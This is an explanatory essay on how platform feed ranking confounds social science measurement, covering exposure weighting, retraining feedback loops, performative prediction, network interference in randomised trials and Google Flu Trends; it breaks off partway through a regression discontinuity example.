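# Why social science measurement breaks when algorithms shape the behaviour being measured

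## What is measured and how feed ranking enters the data

Social scientists used to find out what people want, believe and do mostly by asking them. Many now use records from platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), which show what posts people like, which accounts they follow and how long they spend on a video. These recorded reactions are called engagement. Unlike surveys, they cover millions of people and don't rely on anyone to remember what they did or admit to it. Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring algorithmically infused societies* that survey answers about phone use or exercise are often wrong for both of these reasons. But platforms also use automated systems to choose and order what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will react to. This is called feed ranking, and it helps produce the behaviour that researchers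 later count.

People can like only the posts that a platform's ranker shows them, so counts of likes partly reflect the ranking. Suppose a researcher counts a month of likes to find out whether people care more about immigration or housing. Immigration posts collect 200,000 likes and housing posts 100,000, but the platform showed the immigration posts 10 million times and the housing posts 2 million times. People therefore liked 2% of the immigration posts they saw and 5% of the housing posts, which suggests that they care more about housing. Even these percentages are unreliable, because the platform also chooses who sees each post and favours people who seem likely to react. Wagner and colleagues describe such data as "collected under the algorithm". Algorithmic confounding is the error of mistaking a pattern that the system's design produced for a fact about people.

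### How a platform builds a feed

Outsiders can follow the process most closely on X, because the company published parts of its code in 2023 and again in 2025 and 2026. The broad layout is common across the industry. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lum and Lazovich describe a first pass over the available posts that uses little computation, then a model that uses more to rank what remains. TikTok's engineers also separate the two stages in their *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026). The steps on X are roughly as follows.

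1. The system gathers candidates. Scoring every post for every user would take far too much computing, so it first collects a pool. The 2023 code assembled about 1,500 posts per request, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*; for the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the figure at some 1,700. Some posts come from accounts the user follows, and the rest from a search for posts that match the user's interests and past reactions. Filters drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen and, in the 2025 code, anything more than 48 hours old.
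2. A model predicts how the user would react to each candidate. The list that X (2026) published in May has 15 reactions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it.
3. The system combines the predictions into a score, $S = \sum_k w_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the company gives it. Blocking and reporting carry negative weights.
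4. It adjusts the scores (for instance, to stop one author from filling the screen), sorts the posts, shows the top ones and mixes in advertisements.
5. It logs what the user does.
6. It uses the log again. A user's recent reactions feed the next round of predictions about that user, and reactions from everyone serve as training data for later versions of the models.

The weights in step 3 strongly affect the ranking, and they express a business judgement. In the 2023 release, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, and another has a 2% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply. Counting only those two reactions, the widely liked post scores 0.1675 and the argued-over post 0.2125, so the argued-over post ranks higher. Li and Gao note that in August 2026 X published weights that put a reply at 5.0. If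 the like weight stays at 0.5, the scores become 0.125 and 0.085, and the order flips even though users are just as likely to like or reply to each post as before.

Nearly everything an outside researcher can collect comes from the log in step 5, and usually only from its public part: counts of likes and reposts, and the text of replies. The company keeps the candidate pool, the predictions and each post's position on the screen private. It usually keeps exposure private too, meaning what the platform showed a user, whether or not the user reacted. A public view count gives a total but doesn't identify the viewers. X does keep records of exposure, because it needs them to avoid showing people the same post twice.

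Researchers often compare the ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no ranking by predicted engagement. The comparison is useful, but past recommendations also affect the chronological feed because they helped decide whom people follow. Lum and Lazovich showed this in a small simulation of 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution. They gave a few accounts an arbitrary boost in the ranking for 50 rounds and let users follow each account they saw with a probability of 5%. They then measured the ratio of the boosted accounts' appearances in the ranked feed to their appearances in the chronological one. With a small continuing boost, the ratio fell below one, as if the system were suppressing those accounts, and even with a very large boost it barely rose above one. The earlier boost had already gained these accounts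 followers, so they also appeared more often in the chronological feed.

### Exposure, engagement, attitudes and society

Studies of platforms tend to conflate four things: what people saw, how they reacted, what they think, and what happens to a society as a result. Evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the next.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) measured only exposure, using 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. For accounts that imitated left-leaning users, the ranked For You feed carried 80.3% more toxic content than the Following feed, which is limited to accounts the user follows. There was no significant difference for accounts that imitated right-leaning users. Because the accounts were synthetic, the study could measure what X served but not how it affected real users'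 emotions or votes, or whether they scrolled past it.

Engagement is also a poor guide to attitudes. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, who answered a questionnaire about their personal values and installed a browser extension that copied both of their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to gain prominence in For You than posts that fitted them. Replies seem to be the reason. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the team explains that most of the accounts people followed matched their values, and that people engaged with plenty of agreeable posts, mostly by liking them. When they replied, it was often to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the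 team concludes that X's ranker treated them as a much stronger signal than likes.

Stanford HAI's own news item, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That claim is too broad because "engagement" includes both likes and angry replies, which can express opposite reactions to a post.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts about opposing groups, and that users said these posts made them feel worse. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-sorted people's feeds by the values they said they wanted to see, and found that the new order had no correlation with the engagement-based one.

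It is harder still to infer effects on society from changes in attitudes. A thousand users might switch to a different feed and become less affectively polarized, meaning that the gap narrows between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Politicians and newspapers would still write for the feed that everybody else has. If the whole platform switched, they might write differently. Adding up individual changes leaves out that response, so the effect could be much larger than it was among the thousand users, or smaller, or of another kind.

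### Four kinds of validity

Methodologists have named the ways a study can fail here, and a study that avoids one can still go wrong in another.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what the researcher says it measures. Suppose a researcher measures how civil people are online by counting hostile posts. Wagner and colleagues observe that a platform's hate-speech detector can affect such a measure. If the platform installs a stricter detector, the count will fall, even though people may be as rude as before.

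A study has internal validity if it correctly identifies a cause in the setting it examined. Researchers have often reported that false news spreads faster than true news on Twitter, and have looked for the cause in human psychology, such as a taste for novelty or outrage. Li and Gao object that the data come from a ranked feed, so the ranker may explain part of the speed. In their corpus of X posts from the 2024 election, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. If a ranker simply adds up reactions, quick likes and reposts can make up for missing replies. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker and ran it on simulated users. Changing its weights did little to reduce the extra exposure that low-credibility posts received, and sometimes increased it. Their extra exposure did shrink when posts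 needed a minimum of predicted replies and quotes to get their full boost. This makes ranking a credible part of the explanation, but a simulation can't establish how large a part it played on the real platform.

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for other people, platforms and settings. Lum and Lazovich note that some platforms mostly show posts from accounts the user follows, while others rely almost entirely on inferred interests. A finding about one kind of platform may therefore not hold on the other. Results also depend on who is in the sample. Epstein and colleagues found that the content X amplified was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans, so a sample with a different party balance would have produced a different average.

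Finally, temporal validity is whether a finding still holds after the system and its users have changed. The same study is an example, because its data date from autumn 2024 and it came out in August 2026. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the favouring of replies was "no longer true". According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that a month earlier X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. That may be true, but the figure comes from a company insider, and checking it from outside would mean recruiting people and collecting their feeds again. Even if the study is entirely right about 2024, it may not describe what users see now.

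### From a general diagnosis to three practical problems

The best-known general statement of the difficulty is Wagner and colleagues' article in *Nature*. They call societies in which human and algorithmic behaviour jointly shape social life "algorithmically infused", and they set out three challenges in measuring them. Their argument uses no new data, but its examples are easy to recognise on any large platform.

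The first problem is the poor quality of measurements. Turning an idea such as "political leaning" into a number requires a chain of assumptions, which researchers ought to state and test. Machine-learning classifiers tend to obscure those assumptions. The thing under study may also shift, and not equally for everyone, because companies personalise their systems and run experiments on only some users. Two people in the same dataset may therefore have been using different versions of the product.

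They next consider the effects of measurement. Traffic forecasts change traffic, and popularity rankings change what is popular. Arrest records can carry old inequities into new decisions if officials treat them as a measure of crime. Engagement is also a measure with consequences, because TikTok's engineers try to increase a number that a researcher might read as a sign of what people like. The *X-Rec Technical Report* presents the launch of a new component on TikTok as a success because engagement with one category of content rose by about 4.1% and overall engagement by about 0.01%.

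The remaining challenge is that existing social theories do not account for algorithms. Homophily is the tendency of people to choose friends like themselves. Sociologists developed the theory by watching, for instance, how pupils make friends at school. On a platform, a recommender suggests whom to befriend. Its designers may have based it on this theory, in which case the data will confirm the theory whether or not people would have chosen that way by themselves. Wagner and colleagues call for new theories that cover people and algorithms together, but they do not offer one and leave open how best to build it.

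For the reasons above, feed ranking is one source of the practical problems researchers face when they work with a dataset.

The companies also control the data. X has been unusually open about its code, but Bekavac and Mayer still found 13 points at which the live system of the 2025 release depended on something the company had withheld, including the ranking model, the criteria by which its language model Grok labels a post as spam, and the real values of 30 ranking weights. In August 2026 X released the weights too, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But the weights don't show which posts reached which people, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. European law now gives some researchers a right to ask for more.

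Platforms often change their ranking formulas. X had already revised its published weights once by the time of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an early commentary on the 2023 release. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines of code at once and left unused parts of the old system in the files. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 settings that this dead code refers to but that no longer exist anywhere in the release. An auditor who assumed the old code was still in use would have described a feed that X had stopped running.

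## How ranking biases inference, in a simple model

The number of clicks on a topic equals the number of times the platform shows it, multiplied by the chance that someone who sees it clicks. Suppose users like topics A and B equally and click on 5% of the posts they see about either one. If the ranker fills 80,000 of the 100,000 places in their feeds with posts about A and the other 20,000 with posts about B, A collects 4,000 clicks and B collects 1,000. A researcher who has only the clicks will conclude that people prefer A by four to one. With ten times as many feeds, the counts would be 40,000 and 10,000, and the researcher would be more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

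This is the simplest form of algorithmic confounding, which affects more than clicks. In *Algorithmically confounded*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik describes how Johan Ugander and colleagues found in 2011 that an unusually large number of Facebook users had about 20 friends. Facebook was prompting people with few friends to add more until they reached 20. Someone who didn't know this could have invented a theory about why 20 is a natural size for a social circle. Salganik suggests thinking of platform data as observations from a casino. You can learn something about people there, as long as you remember that the owners designed the place to make them gamble.

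### Correcting clicks for exposure

A researcher who knows how often the ranker showed each topic can divide each topic's clicks by its probability of exposure. Topic A filled 80% of the places, so its 4,000 clicks become 4,000 / 0.8 = 5,000. Topic B filled 20%, so its 1,000 clicks become 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000, and the apparent preference for A disappears. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting. Each click on B counts five times to make up for the places where B could have appeared but didn't.

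On a personalised feed, the probabilities have to be right for each kind of user. Suppose half of all users are football fans, who click on 10% of the football posts they see, and the other half click on 2%. The average is 6%. The ranker shows a football post to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 fans, 900 see it and 90 click; out of 1,000 others, 100 see it and 2 click. The click rate is therefore 92 out of 1,000 views, or 9.2%. Dividing the fans' clicks by 0.9 and the others' by 0.1 gives 100 + 20 = 120 clicks from 2,000 people, which is the true average of 6%. But this works only if the ranker chose at random who saw the post within each group. If it also picked the keenest fans, using data that the researcher lacks, the corrected figure will still be too high.

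The method fails completely if the ranker never showed B, because there are no clicks to weight and no calculation can recover what users would have done. Very small probabilities are almost as bad. If B fills one place in a thousand, 100,000 places contain about 100 posts on B and yield about 5 clicks, each of which counts 1,000 times. Chance could easily produce 3 clicks or 7 instead, which would make the estimate 3,000 or 7,000.

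Whether a post is in the feed is also a crude measure of exposure, because people pay more attention to the top. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured this with 585 American Reddit users. Participants looked at screenshots of the site's trending page, each with ten posts, and chose between one and three that they would like to read more about. Different people saw the same ten posts in rotated order, so the team could compare the same post at different ranks. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 lowered its odds of engagement by about 40%, which means that a post 25% of people would choose at the top would be chosen by about 17% at those ranks. Yet people rated posts as equally relevant, trustworthy and well made wherever they appeared, and they rarely named position as a reason for their choice. The effect is probably larger on a real feed, where people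 don't have to choose anything and many never scroll as far as the tenth post.

All of this requires exposure probabilities, which companies often don't record. Many systems draw an item at random from a weighted list without working out its exact probability, and with a huge catalogue that calculation takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, July 2026) proposes a record that needs less computation. Alongside the item it showed, the platform would log one item it could have shown the same user instead, and the ratio of the two probabilities.

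Suppose the ranker showed someone an angry post, and the logged probability of a calm post filling that place was half as high. Given that one of the two was going to appear, the angry post had a probability of 2/3 and the calm one 1/3. The weights are therefore 1.5 and 3, whereas the full catalogue might have required weights in the millions. An analyst can collect many such pairs and compare the cases in which the angry post appeared by chance with those in which the calm one did. Athey and colleagues call each case a "micro experiment". The analyst needs no data about the users' tastes, since both posts in a pair were candidates for the same person at the same moment.

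The estimate applies to angry posts as the ranker serves them. If those posts are also more political than the calm ones, the estimate includes the effect of their political content. It can't cover posts that had no chance of appearing, and an outside researcher still depends on the company to keep the log and share it.

Companies can get this wrong too, even though they hold all the data. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented case. A team runs a recommender that uses each user's age and location. The team decides that location isn't worth the engineering effort and trains a simpler model, which uses only age, on the latest logs. In those logs, location helped determine who saw what, and some clicks came from good matching by location. The simpler model can't account for location, so it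 attributes those clicks to the items themselves. In the paper's simulation, the click rate dropped for a day and then recovered, because the next logs came from the age-only system. But when two versions of a recommender ran side by side and trained on a shared log, the error lasted as long as the comparison did. Separate logs removed the error but left each version with less data.

### When the ranker learns from the clicks

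A platform uses the clicks to train its ranker, so an error in one round can become the starting point of the next. Suppose the ranker divides the next 100,000 places in proportion to the square of each topic's clicks, which were 4,000 for A and 1,000 for B. The squaring rule is invented, but real systems also tend to favour the leading topic disproportionately, because they sort posts by score and show the ones at the top. Users still click on 5% of the posts they see about either topic.

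| Round | Places for A | Places for B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 94,118 | 5,882 | 4,706 | 294 |
| 3 | 99,611 | 389 | 4,981 | 19 |
| 4 | 99,998 | 2 | 5,000 | 0 |

After three retrainings B has disappeared, although users like it as much as A, and there are no clicks on B left to correct. Total clicks stay at 5,000 in every round, so a company that tracked only overall engagement wouldn't notice the change. The gap doesn't have to start at four to one. If A began with 10% more clicks than B by chance, its lead would reach 4.6 to 1 after four retrainings.

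The growth depends on the ranking rule. A ranker that allocated places in proportion to clicks would stay at four to one indefinitely. One that divided clicks by exposure before training would return to equal shares the first time it trained.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, ran a much fuller version of this exercise. They simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. Each user had fixed tastes and chose one item per step, based partly on those tastes and partly on the item's place in the list. Four standard recommenders each used a different basis for their suggestions: an item's popularity, its attributes, friends' choices, or patterns in everyone's past choices (matrix factorisation). For comparison, the simulations also included a random recommender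 and an ideal one based on users' true tastes.

When the systems trained only once, the choices of similar users at first overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, then returned to that level. When the systems retrained at every step, the overlap rose above that level and kept growing, without a corresponding gain in how much users got out of their choices. This growth occurred with every recommender except the random one. The users the systems served worst tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their neighbours'. A sociologist with only the logs would see a community with strongly shared tastes, but the retraining would have produced some of that similarity.

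Chaney and colleagues also tested weighting, which in their preliminary results increased users' utility and reduced the excess similarity. They suggest that social scientists could use such weights on platform data, and they ask companies to at least log which recommender was running. Their numbers depend on the assumption that tastes never change. If recommendations also change what people like, as they may over several years, there are no fixed "true" preferences to recover.

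There is also evidence of the loop in a live system. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a randomly chosen group more videos in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the ranker had shown some of these users too little celebrity content to produce evidence that they liked it. In their account, the campaign produced that evidence, and the ranker then recommended more celebrity content. Because the platform chose the group at random, the campaign must have caused the increase, but the explanation is less certain. Changes in the mix of videos that users later received support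 it, though a new late-night habit could account for part of the persistence.

### Does retraining settle down?

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) framed this mathematically. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, a ranker that predicts a user will watch football shows that user football, which makes the user more likely to watch it.

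Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people generate while the company uses that model, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the model's error on a data point $Z$. Retraining picks whichever model has the lowest average error on the data that the previous one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

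A model is a performatively stable point if retraining leaves it unchanged. In other words, it is the best model for the data that its own use brings about:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. The precise condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point (strong convexity), and $\beta$ is a maximum for how fast the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change (smoothness). Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so if that ratio is one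 half, five retrainings remove at least 96% of the distance.

Adding numbers to their example of a biased coin shows why this matters for measurement. Suppose a group of users would click on some kind of post 70% of the time if the ranker predicted a neutral 50%, and each percentage point the prediction rises above 50% increases the chance of a click by 0.2 points. Starting from 50%, successive retrainings predict 70%, 74% and 74.8%, approaching 75%. At 75%, the prediction matches the actual click rate, so a researcher who checked it against the data would find no error, even though 5 of those 75 points come from the prediction's own effect on users.

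Social theories can become accurate in the same way. Homophily was one example, and the transitivity of friendship is another. If you are friends with both Alice and Bob, they are more likely than two random people to be friends with each other. Sociologists found this pattern offline long before it turned up on Facebook. But as Salganik points out, Facebook's data scientists knew the theory, and its "People You May Know" feature suggests friends of friends, which adds to the transitivity in the data. This effect is much harder to notice than the spike at 20 friends, because sociologists expect to find transitivity.

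A stable model can have a higher error than an unstable one. In the coin example, a model that predicted 83% would be wrong about the average, since only 77% of users would click, but it would have a lower squared error than the stable model because it makes people more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest error of any available model.

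Retraining may also never settle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. The large neural networks behind commercial feeds don't satisfy one of them, strong convexity. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but elections and ageing users can change the data even when the model stays the same. The theory therefore gives researchers no reason to assume that the feed they are studying has settled.

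### One person's feed and everybody's

Randomisation gets rid of confounding. If chance decides who receives a new feed, then differences in taste can't explain a difference between the groups. But the usual analysis also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own feed. Interference means that other people's feeds matter too. A simple way to write this down is

$$Y_i = aT_i + bp$$

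where $Y_i$ is the outcome for person $i$, $T_i$ is 1 if that person has the new feed and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of all users who have it.

Let $a = 1$ and $b = 4$. If researchers give the new feed to a few hundred people among millions, $p$ is almost zero. Those people score 1 and everyone else scores 0, so the measured effect is 1. If the company switches the whole platform, $p$ goes from 0 to 1 and everyone's outcome rises by 5. A larger trial doesn't close the gap. With half of all users on the new feed, they score 1 + 2 = 3 and the others score 2, so the difference is still 1. If $b$ were −3, the measured benefit would also be 1, but the full switch would make everyone worse off by 2.

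Influence between friends is one source of $b$. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide experiment in which Facebook let American users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The direct effect was 60,000 extra votes. Contagion through friends added 280,000, so the total was more than five times the direct effect.

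*Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) shows how such chains affect an ordinary A/B test, in which a company gives a feature to some users and compares them with the rest. It simulates networks of up to a billion users, who post more when they see their friends post more. Suppose one extra post leads the user's friends to write 0.8 of a post between them, which leads their friends to write 0.64, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 posts, as in the toy model, but the A/B test measures only about 1. In general, if each step passes on a fraction $r$, the test measures about $1 - r$ of the effect of a full launch, which is half when $r$ is 0.5 and a tenth when it is 0.9. Running the test for longer doesn't help, because the posts that spread through friends reach both groups equally and cancel out in the comparison.

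That rule holds on networks where people have similar numbers of friends. Where a few accounts have far more friends than the rest, the same influence per friend spreads further and the test misses more. These results come from simulations, but there are signs of the same pattern in practice. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) reports that on a major social network, sharing features often had larger effects on engagement as more users received them.

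Creators' adaptation to ranking is another source of bias. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, squidgetx, a blogger who used to work at a social media company, describes an internal test in which the company turned off ranking for a small group of users for a few weeks. They scrolled past more posts and spent less time on the platform, and the internal report took this as proof that ranking was good for them. But squidgetx objects that creators had spent years adapting to the ranker. They could post a lot of mediocre material because the ranker would hide most of it, whereas the test group saw all of it. On a platform that had never had a ranker, much of that material might not exist. This is one person's recollection of an unpublished report, but the reasoning applies to any small test of a chronological feed.

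Social norms can even give $a$ and $b$ opposite signs. In an experiment described in Brookings' *Product market traps in social media*, American college students valued four weeks of TikTok at $55 on average while everyone around them was using it. Yet they would have paid $24 on average to have it switched off for the whole campus, themselves included. If the treatment is quitting, $a$ is a loss of $55 and $a + b$ is a gain of $24, so $b$ is a gain of about $79. The published study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, concludes that the standard measure of consumer welfare is positive for these platforms but turns negative once losses to non-users are included.

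### What larger designs can recover

The obvious remedy is to randomise groups of people who influence one another, such as schools or clusters of friends. Treated people then have mostly treated friends, so the comparison includes part of $b$. In Trencséni's model, if a share $\phi$ of friendships stays inside the clusters, the test recovers about $(1-r)/(1-r\phi)$ of the full effect. With $r = 0.8$ and a true effect of 5, the estimate is 1.7 when clusters contain half of all friendships and 3.6 when they contain 90%.

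Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tested this on a set of changes meant to encourage sharing. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters and then ran two experiments in parallel on a 2% sample of all users. The changes raised the number of shares by 7.8% when they randomised individuals and by 26.6% when they randomised clusters. A full launch would probably have a larger effect still, since only 44.7% of all sharing took place within a cluster.

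Using clusters makes estimates less precise, because people in the same cluster resemble one another and so add less information than the same number of strangers. After 28 days of the cluster experiment, the estimated effect on how many users of the main app were still active a week later was 0.17%, with a confidence interval from −0.32% to 0.66%. Min and colleagues had to adjust for users' earlier behaviour to get a more precise estimate of 0.12%, with an interval from 0.001% to 0.24%. University researchers with forty schools would have far less data.

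Randomising clusters also misses effects that operate above the cluster level. Suppose that, of the $b = 4$ in the toy model, 3 comes from friends on the same campus and 1 from creators who respond to the platform as a whole. Randomising campuses would then give an estimate of 4, which still leaves out the creators' part. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, lists several ways in which heavy social media use could harm teenagers who have given it up. Their friends may still show them posts, distress may spread from one person to another, and they may miss out on a social life that has moved online. A trial that randomised schools could capture much of this. It would miss another effect on Felton's list, the adaptation of larger institutions to widespread social media use, because those institutions respond to use across the whole country.

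The company itself can also treat different shares of its users at different times and compare the population averages. In the toy model, the average outcome is $(a+b)p$, or 0.5 with 10% of users treated and 4.5 with 90%. Dividing the difference of 4 by the change of 0.8 in $p$ gives the right answer, 5, without a map of who knows whom. But if something else raises everyone's outcome by 1 between the two tests, the estimate becomes 6.25. The method also assumes that the average rises linearly with $p$. That is false for a feature such as group chat, which people adopt only once enough of their friends have. For such features, Trencséni recommends running the A/B test at several treated shares. If the difference between the treated and control groups shrinks as more users are treated, the behaviour is spreading into the control group.

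### The argument over individual trials

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude from problems like these that trials that randomise individuals can't show how platforms affect polarisation or democracy. This stronger conclusion covers the well-known trials that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. They argue that societies with social media are complex systems, in which the parts interact so much that effects on individuals don't add up to effects on the whole.

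Besides interference, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to hysteresis, which means that removing a cause doesn't undo its effect. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would remain almost as fluent as before, but that wouldn't show that Duolingo had taught them nothing. Trials that ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks have the same weakness. A short trial would also make smoking look healthy, because smokers who give up for two weeks become irritable and put on weight. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no simple way to correct for these biases afterwards. They expect the biases mostly to make effects look too small, though they accept that negative feedback could weaken or reverse an effect at the level of society.

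Interference doesn't make such a trial wrong about the people in it, which is the best starting point for a defence. In the toy model, 1 is the correct answer for somebody who changes their own feed while everyone else keeps theirs. Felton, who shares many of the doubts about using these trials to judge social media as a whole, still thinks they can inform a person's decision to quit or a parent's decision about a child. These trials are also robust to outside events in a way the larger designs are not. Both groups live through the same weeks, so an election or a change of season affects them equally and drops out of the comparison.

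Researchers who run such trials often accept this limit. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to feed experiments, calls experiments on the live platform the gold standard for measuring causal effects, and says its own method can't be used for designs that change the experience of whole groups together. In a similar debate about criminal justice, Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle* defends randomised trials as incremental tests in a specific context that need replication before anyone applies their results to entire populations.

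Problems arise when readers, or the researchers themselves, apply findings about individuals to society. The academics who paid people to leave Facebook before the 2020 election warned against generalising too far, but thought that their results "can inform readers' priors" about social media in the last weeks of a campaign. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, considers that position incoherent. That seems too harsh if the claim is about individuals who leave for a few weeks. But a claim about elections needs an estimate of $b$, which this kind of trial doesn't provide. A finding of no effect has the same limit, because $a$ can be zero while $a + b$ is large.

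Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend an alternative that combines individual trials with observational data and explicit models of how behaviour spreads. Their example is Community Notes, the system on X in which users add fact-checks to posts. Experiments had shown that a note makes people less likely to share a misleading post. Modellers added that reduction to a model of contagion, fitted the model to data from the 2020 US election, and predicted that notes would hardly change how much misinformation people saw, because influential accounts spread so much of it before a note appears. Later observational studies found that the notes were too slow to reduce engagement with misinformation by much.

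## Studies of platform records

Observational studies use records of what people did when nobody had assigned them to an experimental group. The records can cover a whole platform for years, so they can capture effects that pass between users, which trials on individuals miss. But they make it much harder to tell what caused the behaviour than trials do.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a famous early attempt to measure society from platform records. From 2008, Google used counts of searches to estimate what share of American doctor visits were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published the same figure, but usually about two weeks late. Google's engineers tested 50 million search terms against 1,152 of the CDC's data points and kept the 45 terms they judged best. With so many candidates, some were bound to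 match without having anything to do with flu. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, for example, because its season coincides with flu season. Their first model missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which didn't follow the usual winter pattern, and they revised it that year.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) showed in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the revised model erred in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In a note on the paper, Lazer wrote that the model overestimated flu by 130% at the peak of the 2012–13 season. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model.

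Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine contributed to the errors of its Google Flu Trends model. In June 2011 the company announced that it was suggesting additional searches, so someone who looked up flu might be prompted to look up flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as fever and cough would return possible diagnoses, which could lead people to look up the difference between a cold and the flu. Searches on both subjects closely tracked the model's errors. The model was built on the assumption that a given level of flu searches always meant the same amount of flu, so it would have counted the extra searches as extra illness.

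This evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 terms, so outsiders couldn't check whether the new features had affected them. The run of overestimates also began months before the announcement about diagnoses, so the announcement probably didn't start it. The most common explanation at the time was that alarming news coverage had made healthy people search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but the errors had started much earlier, and the model had still worked during previous scares.

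The searches did contain useful information. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with older CDC figures and corrected for the model's recent errors, the average error fell to 0.23 points, about a quarter less than when projecting from the CDC figures alone. But this correction required an independent count of the same thing. Researchers who measure public interest in politics by counting likes have no such count to check against.

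### Using a design change as evidence

A change to a platform can also help researchers if they know when it happened. They can compare behaviour just before and just after a feature launches to estimate how much of that behaviour the feature produced. If everyone gets the feature at once, the estimate also includes effects that spread between users, at least those that appear quickly.

Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, applied this to Facebook's "People You May Know", the feature that suggests friends of friends. They used dated records of friendships in Facebook's New Orleans network, where other researchers had collected the profiles of about half the members. Facebook launched the feature on 26 March 2008. Malik and Pfeffer fitted one curve to the days before the launch and another to the days after it, and measured the gap between the two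 curves at the launch date. This is called a regression discontinuity design. With straight lines instead of curves, the model is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 tD_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $Y_t$ is the outcome on day $t$, counted from the launch, and $D_t$ is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. $\beta_1$ is the existing trend, $\beta_3$ is any change in that trend, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. $\beta_2$ is the jump, which is the estimated effect.

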